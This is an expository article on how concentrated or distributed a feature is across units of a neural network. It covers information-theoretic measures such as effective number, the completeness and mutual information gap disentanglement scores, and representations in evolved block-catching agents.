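# Distributed and Localised Representations in Neural Networks: Measuring How Concentrated a Feature Is Across Units

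## Local and distributed codes, and how information is counted

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activation vector, and each entry is the output of one unit (also called a neuron). A feature is a property of the input or the task that is reflected in those numbers, such as the class of a handwritten digit, the tense of a verb or the city a sentence is about. A layer has a local representation of a feature when one unit, or very few, hold it, so that a researcher could read it without looking at the rest. It has a distributed representation when the feature is spread across many units, most of which also help represent other things.

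The difference between local and distributed codes matters to anyone who wants to understand or change a trained network. If one unit encodes a verb's tense, a researcher can read the tense from that unit, or switch the unit off and roughly predict the effect. When the tense is encoded in a pattern over five hundred units, any one of them may reveal almost nothing about it, and switching that unit off may damage a dozen unrelated features. Training determines which arrangement a network uses, so researchers have to measure it afterwards. Most of their measures come from information theory, which quantifies in bits how much one variable reveals about another.

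### Grandmother cells and patterns of activity

The debate began in neuroscience. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist teaching at MIT, told his students a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand cells that responded to her, then moved on to "grandmother cells". Theter​m came to refer to the idea that a single neuron can stand for a single complex thing, which textbook authors mainly argued against for decades. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) describes the best-known of the later recordings from epilepsy patients, in which a neuron in the hippocampus fired at seven very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not at pictures of other blonde women. A recording from one cell can't show how many other cells also fire at Aniston, or which untested pictures would excite that cell. Another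 neuron in Roy's survey fired at a spider and a snake but at no other animal.

Geoffrey Hinton argued for distributed codes in a 1984 report, and *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the argument its standard form. A local scheme gives each entity its own computing element, whereas a distributed scheme represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Course slides from the University of Toronto describe this as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons. Hinton and colleagues thought that a brain or network would use separate modules for completely different kinds of thing, and that representations would be distributed only within a module.

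Their main argument was about efficiency. Suppose a group of binary units encodes the position of a dot in a plane. A local code divides the plane into small zones and assigns one unit to each. Precision along a line then grows only with the square root of the number of units, and in a space of $k$ dimensions only with the $k$th root. Coarse coding instead gives each of $n$ units a large circular zone of radius $r$ and lets the zones overlap. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active units changes every time it crosses the edge of a zone, and the line passes through every zone whose centre lies within $r$ of it. The number of distinguishable positions therefore grows as $n \cdot r$, and in $k$ dimensions as $n \cdot r^{k-1}$. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but multiplies the precision of the whole pattern by $2^5 = 32$. Coarse coding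 works only while the dots are few and far apart, since crowded dots blur into one pattern, and only if whatever reads the code needs similar outputs for nearby positions.

The other attraction of distributed codes was generalisation. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the two patterns use many of the same connections. In early demonstrations the experimenter picked suitably similar patterns by hand. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* showed how a network could learn the patterns itself. Every trained network now gets its code this way, so there is no list of what each pattern represents.

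The boundary between local and distributed codes is hard to define. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, examined the two usual criteria and rejected both. The first is how many different inputs a unit responds to. In ASCII, the standard example of a distributed code, each bit is on for many characters. But a grandmother cell also has to respond to many inputs (her face from the left, from the right, in a hat), so the two kinds of unit look the same by this criterion. The second is how many units are active at once. If a network has one unit per letter, showing it an "a" activates one unit, and the code counts as local. Showing the same network "a" and "b" together activates two units, and the code counts as distributed. If the "a" unit is given an exact duplicate, it is also unclear whether the code becomes distributed or remains local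 with a spare unit.

Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, concluded that the two words describe neural codes poorly. Roy keeps them but proposes a different test, which is whether a unit has a meaning without reference to the others. By that test the duplicated "a" unit is still local, however many duplicates there are. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, take what seems the most workable view, that almost every representation is local in some respects and distributed in others, depending on which property of the data one asks about. This means we can't measure how distributed a layer is without first specifying a feature.

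### Composition and superposition

Even with the feature fixed, "distributed" covers at least two different strategies. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) separates them using examples that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 to show how binary units might represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. Thorpe's local code has sixteen units, one per object. His "semi-local" code has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on two of them. His most distributed code has four units, whose sixteen on-off patterns can be assigned to the sixteen objects in any order.

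Olah argues that the second and third codes do different things, although each code has fewer units and busier patterns than the one before. The eight-unit code uses composition. It has separate features for colour and shape, and represents an object by combining them. The four-unit code uses superposition, storing more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Its features are whole objects, as in the local code, and no unit represents "red" or "circle".

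A layer of $m$ binary units has $2^m$ patterns, which composition and superposition must share. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the layer needs $2^n$ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so it can hold at most $m$ such features. If the features never combine, each pattern can stand for a separate item, and the layer can hold $2^m$ of them. Writers often credit distributed representations with both generalisation and the ability to store more features than units. Olah points out that the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, and that more of one leaves less room for the other. A layer can mix the two when features combine only rarely. An object has just one colour, so the four colours can share a small group of overlapping units and the four shapes another. In Thorpe's remaining example, units A and B together mean green, while D and E together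 mean square.

The codes also differ in what a later unit can compute from them with a weighted sum. Suppose the unit should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. With the local code, it only needs positive weights on the units for the first two objects. No choice of weights works with the compositional code. If $b, w, c, t$ are the weights from the black, white, circle and triangle units, then $b+c$ and $w+t$ must both exceed the threshold, while $b+t$ and $w+c$ must both stay below it. This is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to $b+w+c+t$. Hinton and colleagues had found the same problem with a dot's two coordinates.

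Olah uses the same example to warn about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a feature from activations. On the sixteen-unit local code, a probe for "red" would succeed perfectly by adding up the four red-object units, although the code has no feature for red. A successful probe shows that a feature can be computed from a layer's activations, but not that the layer represents it as a feature.

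The term "superposition" can be confusing because philosophers had already used it in a broader sense. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes Tim van Gelder's 1991 analysis, which found people using "distributed" to mean that a representation extends over many units, that it uses coarse coding, or that it is superposed. Van Gelder preferred the last meaning and counted two items as superposed whenever they share units. The eight-unit code is superposed by that definition because the red unit is used for both red circles and red squares, but Olah calls it composition. Current research on neural networks uses the narrower sense.

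### Entropy, mutual information and effective number

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable takes its $i$th value with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in four has $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 = 0.81$ bits, a little less because one can guess it better.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else. For a feature $F$ and a unit $U$,

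$$I(F;U) = H(F) - H(F \mid U),$$

where $H(F \mid U)$ is the average uncertainty about the feature that remains after seeing the unit. Let $F$ be a fair bit, and let $U$ copy it correctly three times out of four. Before looking at $U$ there is 1 bit of uncertainty. After looking, the feature equals what the unit shows with probability 0.75, which leaves 0.81 bits. So the unit carries 0.19 bits. It's worth getting a feel for this scale: a unit that gives the right answer 75% of the time removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty.

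Several measures then ask how evenly something is divided. Let each unit's share be its own mutual information with the feature, divided by the sum of these amounts over all units. The shares add up to 1, so they have an entropy of their own, and its exponential is the effective number of units:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H(p)}.$$

The effective number of units is $e^{H}$ when the entropy $H$ is computed with natural logarithms, or equivalently $2^{H}$ when it is in bits. If one unit holds the entire share, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1. If $n$ units share equally, the effective number is $n$. If three units hold shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the entropy is 1.5 bits and the effective number is $2^{1.5} = 2.83$, slightly under three because the shares are uneven.

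Ecologists count species in a similar way, so a forest with one dominant tree species and nine rare ones scores nearer to one species than to ten. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential of the entropy to count features, whereas the definition above counts units. It calculates the effective number of features in a layer from each feature's share of the layer's total activity. The paper also mentions a related measure from neuroscience, the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 2.67 in the three-unit example. The two measures generally agree on which of two cases is more concentrated, though the participation ratio gives less weight to small shares.

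The effective number can mislead in two ways. It ignores the total, so a thousand units score 1,000 whether each has a thousandth of a bit or a whole bit. It also increases only slightly when many units have very small shares. If one unit has 90% of the sum and a thousand others split the remaining 10% equally, the effective number is about 2.8, which describes neither the one large unit nor the thousand small ones.

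### Four ways to store one bit

The four codes below illustrate these ideas and are small enough to work out by hand. Each stores one fair bit (the feature) in four binary units.

In the local code, unit 1 equals the bit and the other three are independent coin flips. In the copied code, all four units equal the bit. In the noisy copies, each unit copies the bit but flips independently with probability 0.25. In the parity code, three units are coin flips and the fourth is set so that the exclusive-or of all four equals the bit. An odd number of active units therefore means 1, and an even number means 0.

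Each noisy copy carries 0.19 bits, as above, but the four together carry less than the sum of 0.75 bits because they partly repeat one another. All four agree in 32% of cases; the odds are then 81 to 1 that they are right, and about 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain. Three agree against one in 47% of cases, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and leaves 0.47 bits. In the other 21% they split two against two, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. On average 0.46 bits of uncertainty remain, so the four units together carry 0.54 bits.

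In the parity code, unlike the others, no single unit carries information about the bit, because each is equally likely to be on or off whatever the bit is. Sets of two or three units carry none either, because a missing unit could still change an odd count of active units to an even one. All four units together determine the bit with certainty.

Two other counts accompany the effective number. The reading count is the smallest number of units that together carry all the layer's information about the feature. The removal count is the smallest number of units whose removal destroys all of that information.

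| Code | Bits in each unit | Bits in all four | Effective number | Reading count | Removal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 1 each | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Noisy copies | 0.19 each | 0.54 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity | 0 each | 1 | undefined | 4 | 1 |

Asking how distributed a feature is means asking at least three questions: how evenly single units share the information, how many units a reader needs, and how many units must be destroyed to remove the feature. The answers can differ. The copied code and the noisy copies have the same effective number, but a reader needs only one unit for the copied code and all four for the noisy copies. Parity also requires all four units for reading, but it breaks as easily as the local code. The reading count and the removal count together distinguish all four codes, while the effective number and the removal count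 together can't distinguish the copied code from the noisy copies.

These two counts help explain some of the older disputes. The copied code is Spratling and Johnson's duplicated unit. Roy would call it local because each copy has its own meaning, which matches the reading count of 1. Someone counting active units would call it distributed, in line with the effective number of 4. Parity is an extreme case of the definition Roy quotes from Thorpe, that in a distributed code nobody can interpret one unit without knowing the state of the others.

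Resistance to damage comes from redundancy, where several units or groups of units each carry the same information. LibreTexts attributes it more broadly to representations that extend over many units, on the ground that losing one of the many is not catastrophic. That is true of copies, noisy or clean, but not of the parity code, where the feature extends over every unit and losing any one of them loses all the information. Parity is pure synergy, meaning that the information appears only when several units are read together.

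LibreTexts also describes an experiment close to a removal test. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the function of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then damaged the units one at a time. Damaging more local units caused more severe and specific deficits, as would be expected if those units had no copies elsewhere in the network.

In real networks the strict counts need some tolerance. Three of the noisy copies carry 0.45 bits, 83% of what all four carry, so a researcher who accepts 80% would report a reading count of 3. Estimates of mutual information from a finite sample also tend to be slightly too high, by roughly 0.0007 bits for two binary variables and a thousand examples. In the parity code, the single-unit estimates would consist entirely of this error, and computing shares from them would give a meaningless effective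 number between 1 and 4. It helps to check that the single-unit amounts are clearly above zero before computing their shares.

A more basic limitation is that mutual information assumes an ideal decoder. It is maximal for the parity code, although no weighted sum with a threshold recovers the bit on every input (the black circles and white triangles above are the two-unit version of this problem). Mutual information also doesn't show which units the rest of the network uses. If a layer holds four copies of a feature but the next layer reads only the second, removing that copy would disable the network even though the removal count is 4.

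### Turning the axes

All three counts take units one at a time, but units may not be the right pieces to count. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes a layer with $d$ units as a $d$-dimensional space in which each unit is an axis and an activation vector is a point. A feature in this space need not lie along an axis.

Take two units with values $+1$ or $-1$. The first, $x_1$, equals the feature, and the second, $x_2$, is a coin flip, so this is a local code with effective number 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

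$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, $y_2$ is $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ and determines the feature, while $y_1$ is 0 and carries no information about it. When they disagree, the roles of $y_1$ and $y_2$ swap. Each new unit therefore carries exactly half a bit about the feature, and the effective number, the reading count and the removal count all rise from 1 to 2. The total is still 1 bit, because reversing the rotation recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_2$ had been 0 throughout, the same rotation would have produced two equally good copies of the feature, up to scale.

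With four units, a rotation that mixes the local test code evenly (again with values of $+1$ and $-1$) also leaves each unit with about 0.22 bits and raises the effective number to 4. More generally, any reversible change to a layer leaves its total information about a feature unchanged. For example, replacing the first unit of the parity code with the exclusive-or of all four produces the local code. Total information therefore can't distinguish local from distributed codes, and every measure that does distinguish them depends on a choice of axes.

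Olah mentions rotation as a third, "trivial" sense of distributed and sets it aside because it doesn't change the geometry. Bereska and colleagues list it among the ways a unit can become polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, even when the layer holds no more features than it has units. Rotation matters to a researcher who examines or deletes single units, because a feature that lies in one direction of the space can still appear spread across the whole layer.

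In many layers, there is still a reason to examine individual units, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately after the weighted sums. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. A network with rotated axes therefore computes something different, so training can favor features that line up with units. Researchers call axes with this kind of special role a privileged basis. A privileged basis is a reason to look for features in individual units, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be there. This reason disappears where a layer's output goes only into further weighted sums, because the next set of weights can undo any rotation.

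### Sparse activity

In a sparse code, few units are on for any given input. In a local code, information is concentrated, meaning that few units hold a given feature. The two are easy to confuse because a code with one active unit per input seems to be both. Hinton and colleagues connect them by noting that a binary unit can carry at most the entropy of its own on-off state, which is 1 bit if it is on half the time but only 0.08 bits if it is on one time in a hundred. A layer whose units are all rarely active therefore has to use many of them to convey a high-entropy feature.

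Suppose that in Thorpe's sixteen-unit code, exactly one of the sixteen objects appears each time, and all are equally likely. Activity is then about as sparse as it can be, with one unit on and fifteen off. Identifying the object takes 4 bits of information, and each unit alone carries 0.34 bits, because it is on one time in sixteen. These shares are equal, so the effective number is 16. The reading count is 15, since if fifteen units are off, the sixteenth must be on. Although this code is generally called local, it spreads its information about which object appeared as evenly as possible across the units.

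For the narrower question of whether the object is a red circle, one unit gives the whole answer, so the reading count is 1. The effective number is still about 3, because every other unit carries a few thousandths of a bit by exclusion (if the blue-square unit is on, the object isn't a red circle). Removing the red-circle unit would lose no information for an ideal reader, who could tell that the object is a red circle when the other fifteen units are all off.

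Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, found that sparse activity can increase the number of patterns stored in some associative memories. But sparseness is a poor guide to where a feature is represented. In the local test code, half the units are on at any moment, on average, yet one unit carries the entire bit.

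## Entropy and gap scores on images with known factors

Measuring how many units hold a feature requires knowing the feature's value on every input. Photographs rarely come with such labels, so many studies use images from a graphics program, which can record every setting it used. Each image in the dSprites dataset shows one square, oval or heart, in one of six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. Researchers call these settings factors of variation, and each is a feature whose value is known exactly.

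The networks in these studies are mostly variational autoencoders (VAEs). An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, often ten, and rebuilds the image from them. A VAE also adds noise to those numbers, and its training penalises departures from a standard normal distribution. The β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a number β. None of these networks is given the factors during training. Researchers hoped each factor would still be represented by its own unit, which they call a disentangled representation. Two of the scores they use to check for this directly measure how concentrated a factor is.

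### Completeness and its mirror image

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five independent factors: azimuth (how far the teapot is turned), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. Each of their models coded an image in ten units. They then trained a regressor to predict each factor from the ten units, and took from it a number $R_{ij}$ for the importance of unit $i$ in predicting factor $j$. Dividing by the factor's total importance gives each unit's share, $p_{ij}$. With $D$ units, the completeness of factor $j$ is one minus the normalised entropy of these shares:

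$$C_j = 1 - \frac{H(p_{1j}, \dots, p_{Dj})}{\log D}.$$

Completeness, $C$, is 1 if a single unit has all the importance and 0 if all units have equal importance. The effective number of units is $N_{\text{eff}} = D^{\,1-C}$, where $D$ is the number of units in the layer. In a layer of ten units, a completeness of 0.87 corresponds to 1.3 effective units and 0.32 to 4.8. A factor that two units share equally has a completeness of 0.70 in a layer of ten and 0.90 in a layer of a thousand, so it's safer to convert to effective numbers before comparing layers of different widths.

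The same calculation can score a unit instead of a factor. The unit's score is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the shares of its importance that go to each of the $K$ factors. Eastwood and Williams call this score disentanglement and average it over units, weighting each unit by its total importance so that unused units hardly count. A unit that is important for only one factor scores 1, and a unit that is equally important for all factors scores 0.

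The terminology is confusing because "disentanglement" can mean either one specific score or the overall goal. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in their review of metrics, *Measuring Disentanglement*, call completeness "compactness" and the disentanglement score "modularity". *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) swaps Eastwood and Williams's definitions of disentanglement and completeness. Readers therefore have to check the formulas before comparing scores from two papers.

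### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that needs no regressor. They compute the mutual information between a factor $F$ and each unit, subtract the second-largest value from the largest, and divide by the factor's entropy:

$$\text{gap}(F) = \frac{I_{\text{best}} - I_{\text{second}}}{H(F)}.$$

The mutual information gap of a whole model is the average of this over its factors, and lies between 0 and 1.

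Chen and colleagues used the gap rather than the best unit's information alone, which would miss a rotation of the axes. After the 45-degree turn described earlier, the best unit still scores 0.5, whereas the gap is 0. They also wanted to penalise duplication, reasoning that once one unit models a factor reliably, no other unit needs to encode it.

Both scores are computed from a table of factors by units. In the made-up table below, each factor has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Each entry is the mutual information between a factor and a unit, in bits, and is also used here as the importance when computing completeness and disentanglement.

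| Factor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Completeness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Horizontal position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vertical position | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Disentanglement of the unit* | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | undefined | | |

Horizontal position has higher completeness than vertical position because two units carry information about it instead of three. Its gap is lower because those two units are tied, while vertical position has one clear leading unit. The gap depends only on the top two units, so it would stay the same if ten more units each carried half a bit about vertical position, while completeness would fall. The gap also depends on how much information the best unit has. The unit for size is missing half a bit, which lowers the gap to 0.75 but leaves completeness at 1.

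Size is perfectly concentrated in unit 1, but unit 1 also encodes vertical position. Neither completeness nor the gap reflects this sharing, which shows up only in the bottom row. *FAVAE* (2019) reports an extreme case on simple data, where a large β put every factor into a single unit and the gap became large. The paper excluded such models from its comparison.

The horizontal row also doesn't show whether units 2 and 3 carry the same information. Both could encode whether the object is in the left or right half, in which case the layer has only 1 bit about horizontal position. Or one could encode the half and the other the position within it, which gives the layer the full 2 bits. The table would be the same in both cases, because it lists only the information in each unit separately.

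### The test codes, and the choice of regressor

The four test codes show this limitation. The gap is 1 for the local code and 0 for the other three, where the two most informative units tie. So a gap of 0 can mean that any one of four units fully determines the factor, or that no single unit carries any information about it.

Completeness depends on which regressor is used to estimate the importances. Eastwood and Williams used two, the lasso and a random forest. The lasso is a linear model with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes many of the weights to zero. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the data on one unit at a time. A unit's importance is the proportion of cases in which the trees split on it.

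| Code | Gap | Completeness: mutual information | Completeness: lasso | Completeness: forest of ten trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | about 0.1 |
| Noisy copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| Parity | 0 | undefined | undefined | near 0 |

The lasso has no unique answer for the copied code. If four units are identical, both the prediction and the penalty depend only on the sum of their (positive) weights, so putting all the weight on one unit is as good as splitting it four ways. Many solvers adjust one weight at a time and put all the weight on the first copy they reach. Completeness is then 1, the same as if there were only one copy. Noisy copies avoid this problem because each one adds information, and equal noise leads to equal weights.

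In the forest, each tree needs only one split to read the copied code. If trees break ties at random, ten picks among four units are a little uneven, which explains the 0.1. A larger forest would bring it closer to 0. A tree has to split on all four units before it can predict parity, so the units are about equally important. The forest therefore gives parity a score, which mutual information and the lasso do not, but that score is nearly the same as the one for copies. Deleting one unit and retraining the regressor would distinguish the two codes.

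Eastwood and Williams scored the same codes with both regressors. Their baseline was principal components analysis (PCA), a linear method that finds the directions in which the images vary most. They also included InfoGAN, an image generator whose training rewards mutual information between its ten control numbers and the pictures it makes. Average completeness, with the corresponding effective number of units in brackets (a geometric mean over the five factors), was:

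| Model | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.32 (4.8) | 0.52 (3.0) |
| VAE | 0.62 (2.4) | 0.75 (1.8) |
| β-VAE | 0.59 (2.6) | 0.76 (1.7) |
| InfoGAN | 0.72 (1.9) | 0.87 (1.3) |

Every model looks more concentrated with the random forest, although the models are unchanged. PCA still scores lowest and InfoGAN highest, so the comparison between models is more robust than the scores.

Much of the trouble with the lasso is that it can't fit nonlinear relationships. For azimuth in the β-VAE, its prediction error was 0.80, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. Its completeness score of 0.14 therefore describes the weights of a model that barely predicts azimuth. The forest's error was 0.18, so its completeness score of 0.28 is more reliable. Eastwood and Williams report prediction error as a third score, informativeness, and I'd interpret the other two only when this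 error is low.

Azimuth stays spread across units even with a good regressor because it lies on a circle, a reason that has little to do with the quality of the model. A single unit would have to jump from its highest value to its lowest somewhere on the circle, whereas two units can follow the sine and cosine continuously. InfoGAN's code contained roughly such a pair, plus a third unit that behaved like a step function. Carbonneau and colleagues use the same example to argue that forcing a factor into one unit can be counterproductive. They also warn that regressor-based metrics involve more design choices than those based on mutual information, so two implementations of the same metric are more likely to disagree.

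### What counts as a high gap

Chen and colleagues' best β-VAE had a gap of 0.50 on dSprites. Their own method, which penalises statistical dependence between units more heavily, reached 0.53 at best. When they plotted units against factors, models scoring near 0.5 already looked well aligned, while those near 0.1 were clearly mixed. The scores fall short of 1 partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no unit can carry all 5.3 bits of information about rotation. Noise in the VAE's units removes more of the information about the factors.

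Chen and colleagues also trained 200 β-VAEs and compared the gap with an older metric by Higgins and colleagues, which measures how well a linear classifier can tell which factor the experimenter held fixed. The two metrics differed most on a model that ranked above 75% of the others on the older metric but above only 26% on the gap. In that model, only size had a clean unit. The position units were rotated relative to the axes, and two units encoded rotation almost identically, turning the shape in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues count this as a success for the gap, which is fair if the aim is a single unit per factor. However, the low score combines two quite different arrangements, the mixed position units and the nearly duplicate rotation units.

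### Thousands of trained models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of these scores in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE methods, six strengths of regularisation (the extra penalty in each method), 50 random seeds and seven datasets. They scored the models with six metrics, including the gap and Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement, but not completeness.

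All the metrics were correlated except one, a different modularity score. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants and mild on the other datasets. The training method explained on average 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good one. Two networks that differ only in their seed can therefore arrange the same factor differently across their units.

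The scores also weren't interchangeable for choosing settings. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting with the best score on one seed and compared it with a random choice on another seed. When the metric and dataset stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 62.6% with a random metric on the same dataset, and to 54.9% when the dataset was random too, which is not much better than chance.

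They also proved that images alone can't identify the underlying factors. Any set of independent, continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every factor while the overall distribution stays the same. A model built on the mixed variables can produce exactly the same images, so training doesn't favour one factor per unit unless the method or the data favours particular axes. This extends the earlier point about rotation to distributions that a simple rotation would change.

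*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) brought the total to over 14,000 models and examined why the scores disagree. It split the computation of a score into two steps, filling in a table of factors by units and then reducing the table to one number. The entries could be mutual information, importances from boosted decision trees, or the accuracy of a linear classifier given one unit at a time. When computed from the same table, the gap agreed closely with completeness and less well with disentanglement. The gap is therefore a measure of completeness, although its inventors proposed it as a measure of disentanglement.

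Locatello and colleagues found that changing how they filled in the table of importances changed which models ranked highest. Two models that looked about equally disentangled had gap scores of 0.66 and 0.33, but disentanglement scores of 0.77 and 0.94. They recommend the entropy-based scores, with importances from boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally both. Their models rarely spread one factor over several units that encoded nothing else. This helps explain why completeness and disentanglement usually rise together in VAEs, but they may not do so in other networks.

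### Small samples and dependent factors

Filling in the table takes many labelled images. Locatello and colleagues sorted each unit's values into 20 bins and found that scores were fairly stable between runs with 10,000 images but much less stable with 100. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a stress test on synthetic representations, reports that a gap or disentanglement score needs at least about 500 examples to be trustworthy.

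Small samples affect the two scores unequally. With 20 equally filled bins each, two unrelated variables appear to share about 0.03 bits at 10,000 images and 0.6 bits at 500. Suppose one of ten units encodes a factor perfectly and the other nine are unrelated to it. At 500 images, the gap drops from 1 to about 0.85, because it includes only the error for the second-highest unit. Completeness computed from mutual information drops from 1 to below 0.2, because it includes the errors for all nine unrelated units. Even at 10,000 images, completeness is about 0.86.

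Dependence between factors is harder to fix with more data. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit type and colour, which are distinct but correlated in real fruit. If type fully determined colour, a network with one unit for each would have a colour gap of 0, because the type unit would predict colour just as well. *Who Guards the Guardians?* found this problem in its tests, where metrics scored the predictability of one factor from others as if it were a property of the representation.

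### Revised scores and newer models

Both families of score are still in use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for examining representations that combine several kinds of data, reports completeness, disentanglement and the gap together. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) connected the entropy scores to identifiability, the study of when a method can recover the true factors, and extended them into a set called DCI-ES. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies DCI-ES to the features that interpretability methods extract from a model, using importances from a probe. The regressor problem also arises here, because when two extracted features are near-duplicates, completeness depends on how the probe divides its weights between them.

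*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) describes another cause of a low gap. A strong penalty in a β-VAE can remove nearly all the information from its units, and the gap then shrinks towards 0 however that information was distributed. The paper proposes an alternative score that matches each factor to its own unit and penalises redundancy, but shows that this score also degenerates as the information disappears. A gap near 0 is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing how much information the best unit carries about the factor.

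Other revisions score groups of units. *GDLAM* (2026), a model of robot actions, scores its four groups of units. *CLEAR* (2025) divides a layer into a content block and a style block, averages the information that single units carry about a class within each block, and takes the difference between the averages. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) instead measures the information in each block as a whole and takes the difference.

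When each test code is placed in one block and the other block has no information about the bit, the averaged version gives 1 for the copied code, 0.25 for the local code and 0 for parity, so it rewards duplication and misses synergy. The whole-block version gives 1 for all three, because it measures whether the block contains the bit and ignores how the units inside share it. It also requires estimating mutual information for many units at once, which is much harder than for one. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* used two estimators for this reason, and found that they gave different values but ranked the methods consistently.

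## How evolved agents store facts about falling blocks

The image networks in the previous section receive the whole picture every time they compute a code. An agent that acts over time must also remember facts its sensors no longer detect, and it can store each fact in one unit or in many. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) compares how three kinds of network store such facts and defines a score, smearedness, for how widely the facts are spread across units.

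### The block-catching task

The agent sits on the bottom row of a world 16 steps wide, which wraps around at the edges. A block starts 32 steps above and falls one step at a time, drifting steadily left or right. The agent should catch blocks two steps wide and avoid blocks four steps wide. It is six steps wide and has four upward-facing sensors, two at each end, with a two-step blind spot between the pairs.

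An agent's current sensor readings rarely give it enough information. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, used an earlier version of the task and pointed out that only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size. A small block directly above the blind spot activates no sensors, and a block over the agent's left end can produce the same pattern whether it is small or large. To work out the direction of drift, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments. It therefore needs to move to a good position, observe for a few steps and keep the result in memory.

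Hintze and colleagues gave the agent three kinds of controller, each with four inputs, two motor outputs and ten hidden states. A Markov Brain is a network of logic gates, each of which reads one to four binary states and writes one to four. Its genome encodes the wiring as well as the logic, so a gate can connect only a few states. A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes weighted sums of its inputs and hidden values, squashes them to between −1 and 1, and uses ten of the results as the hidden values for the next step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a more elaborate recurrent network that carries forward two sets of ten values.

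Hintze and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient training to find the weights and wiring. For each kind of controller, they evolved 400 separate populations of 100 agents for 10,000 generations. They tested agents on all 64 combinations of size, direction and starting position, multiplying the score by 1.05 for each success and dividing it by 1.05 for each mistake. Perfect play evolved in 154 of the Markov Brain runs, 64 of the LSTM runs and 130 of the RNN runs. Most of the later comparisons use only the agents that played perfectly, which avoids comparing good players with bad ones.

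### Information beyond the sensors

Mutual information between the hidden states and the world would count too much as memory. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene very closely but only because it copies what the sensor chip receives. To exclude such cases, they define representation as the information that hidden states have about the world when the sensor readings are already known:

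$$R = H(W:B \mid S) = I(W;B) - I(W;B;S).$$

$W$ is the state of the world, $B$ is the hidden ("brain") states, and $S$ is the sensors. The group writes the mutual information between $W$ and $B$ given $S$ as $H(W:B \mid S)$. The last term is the information that all three share.

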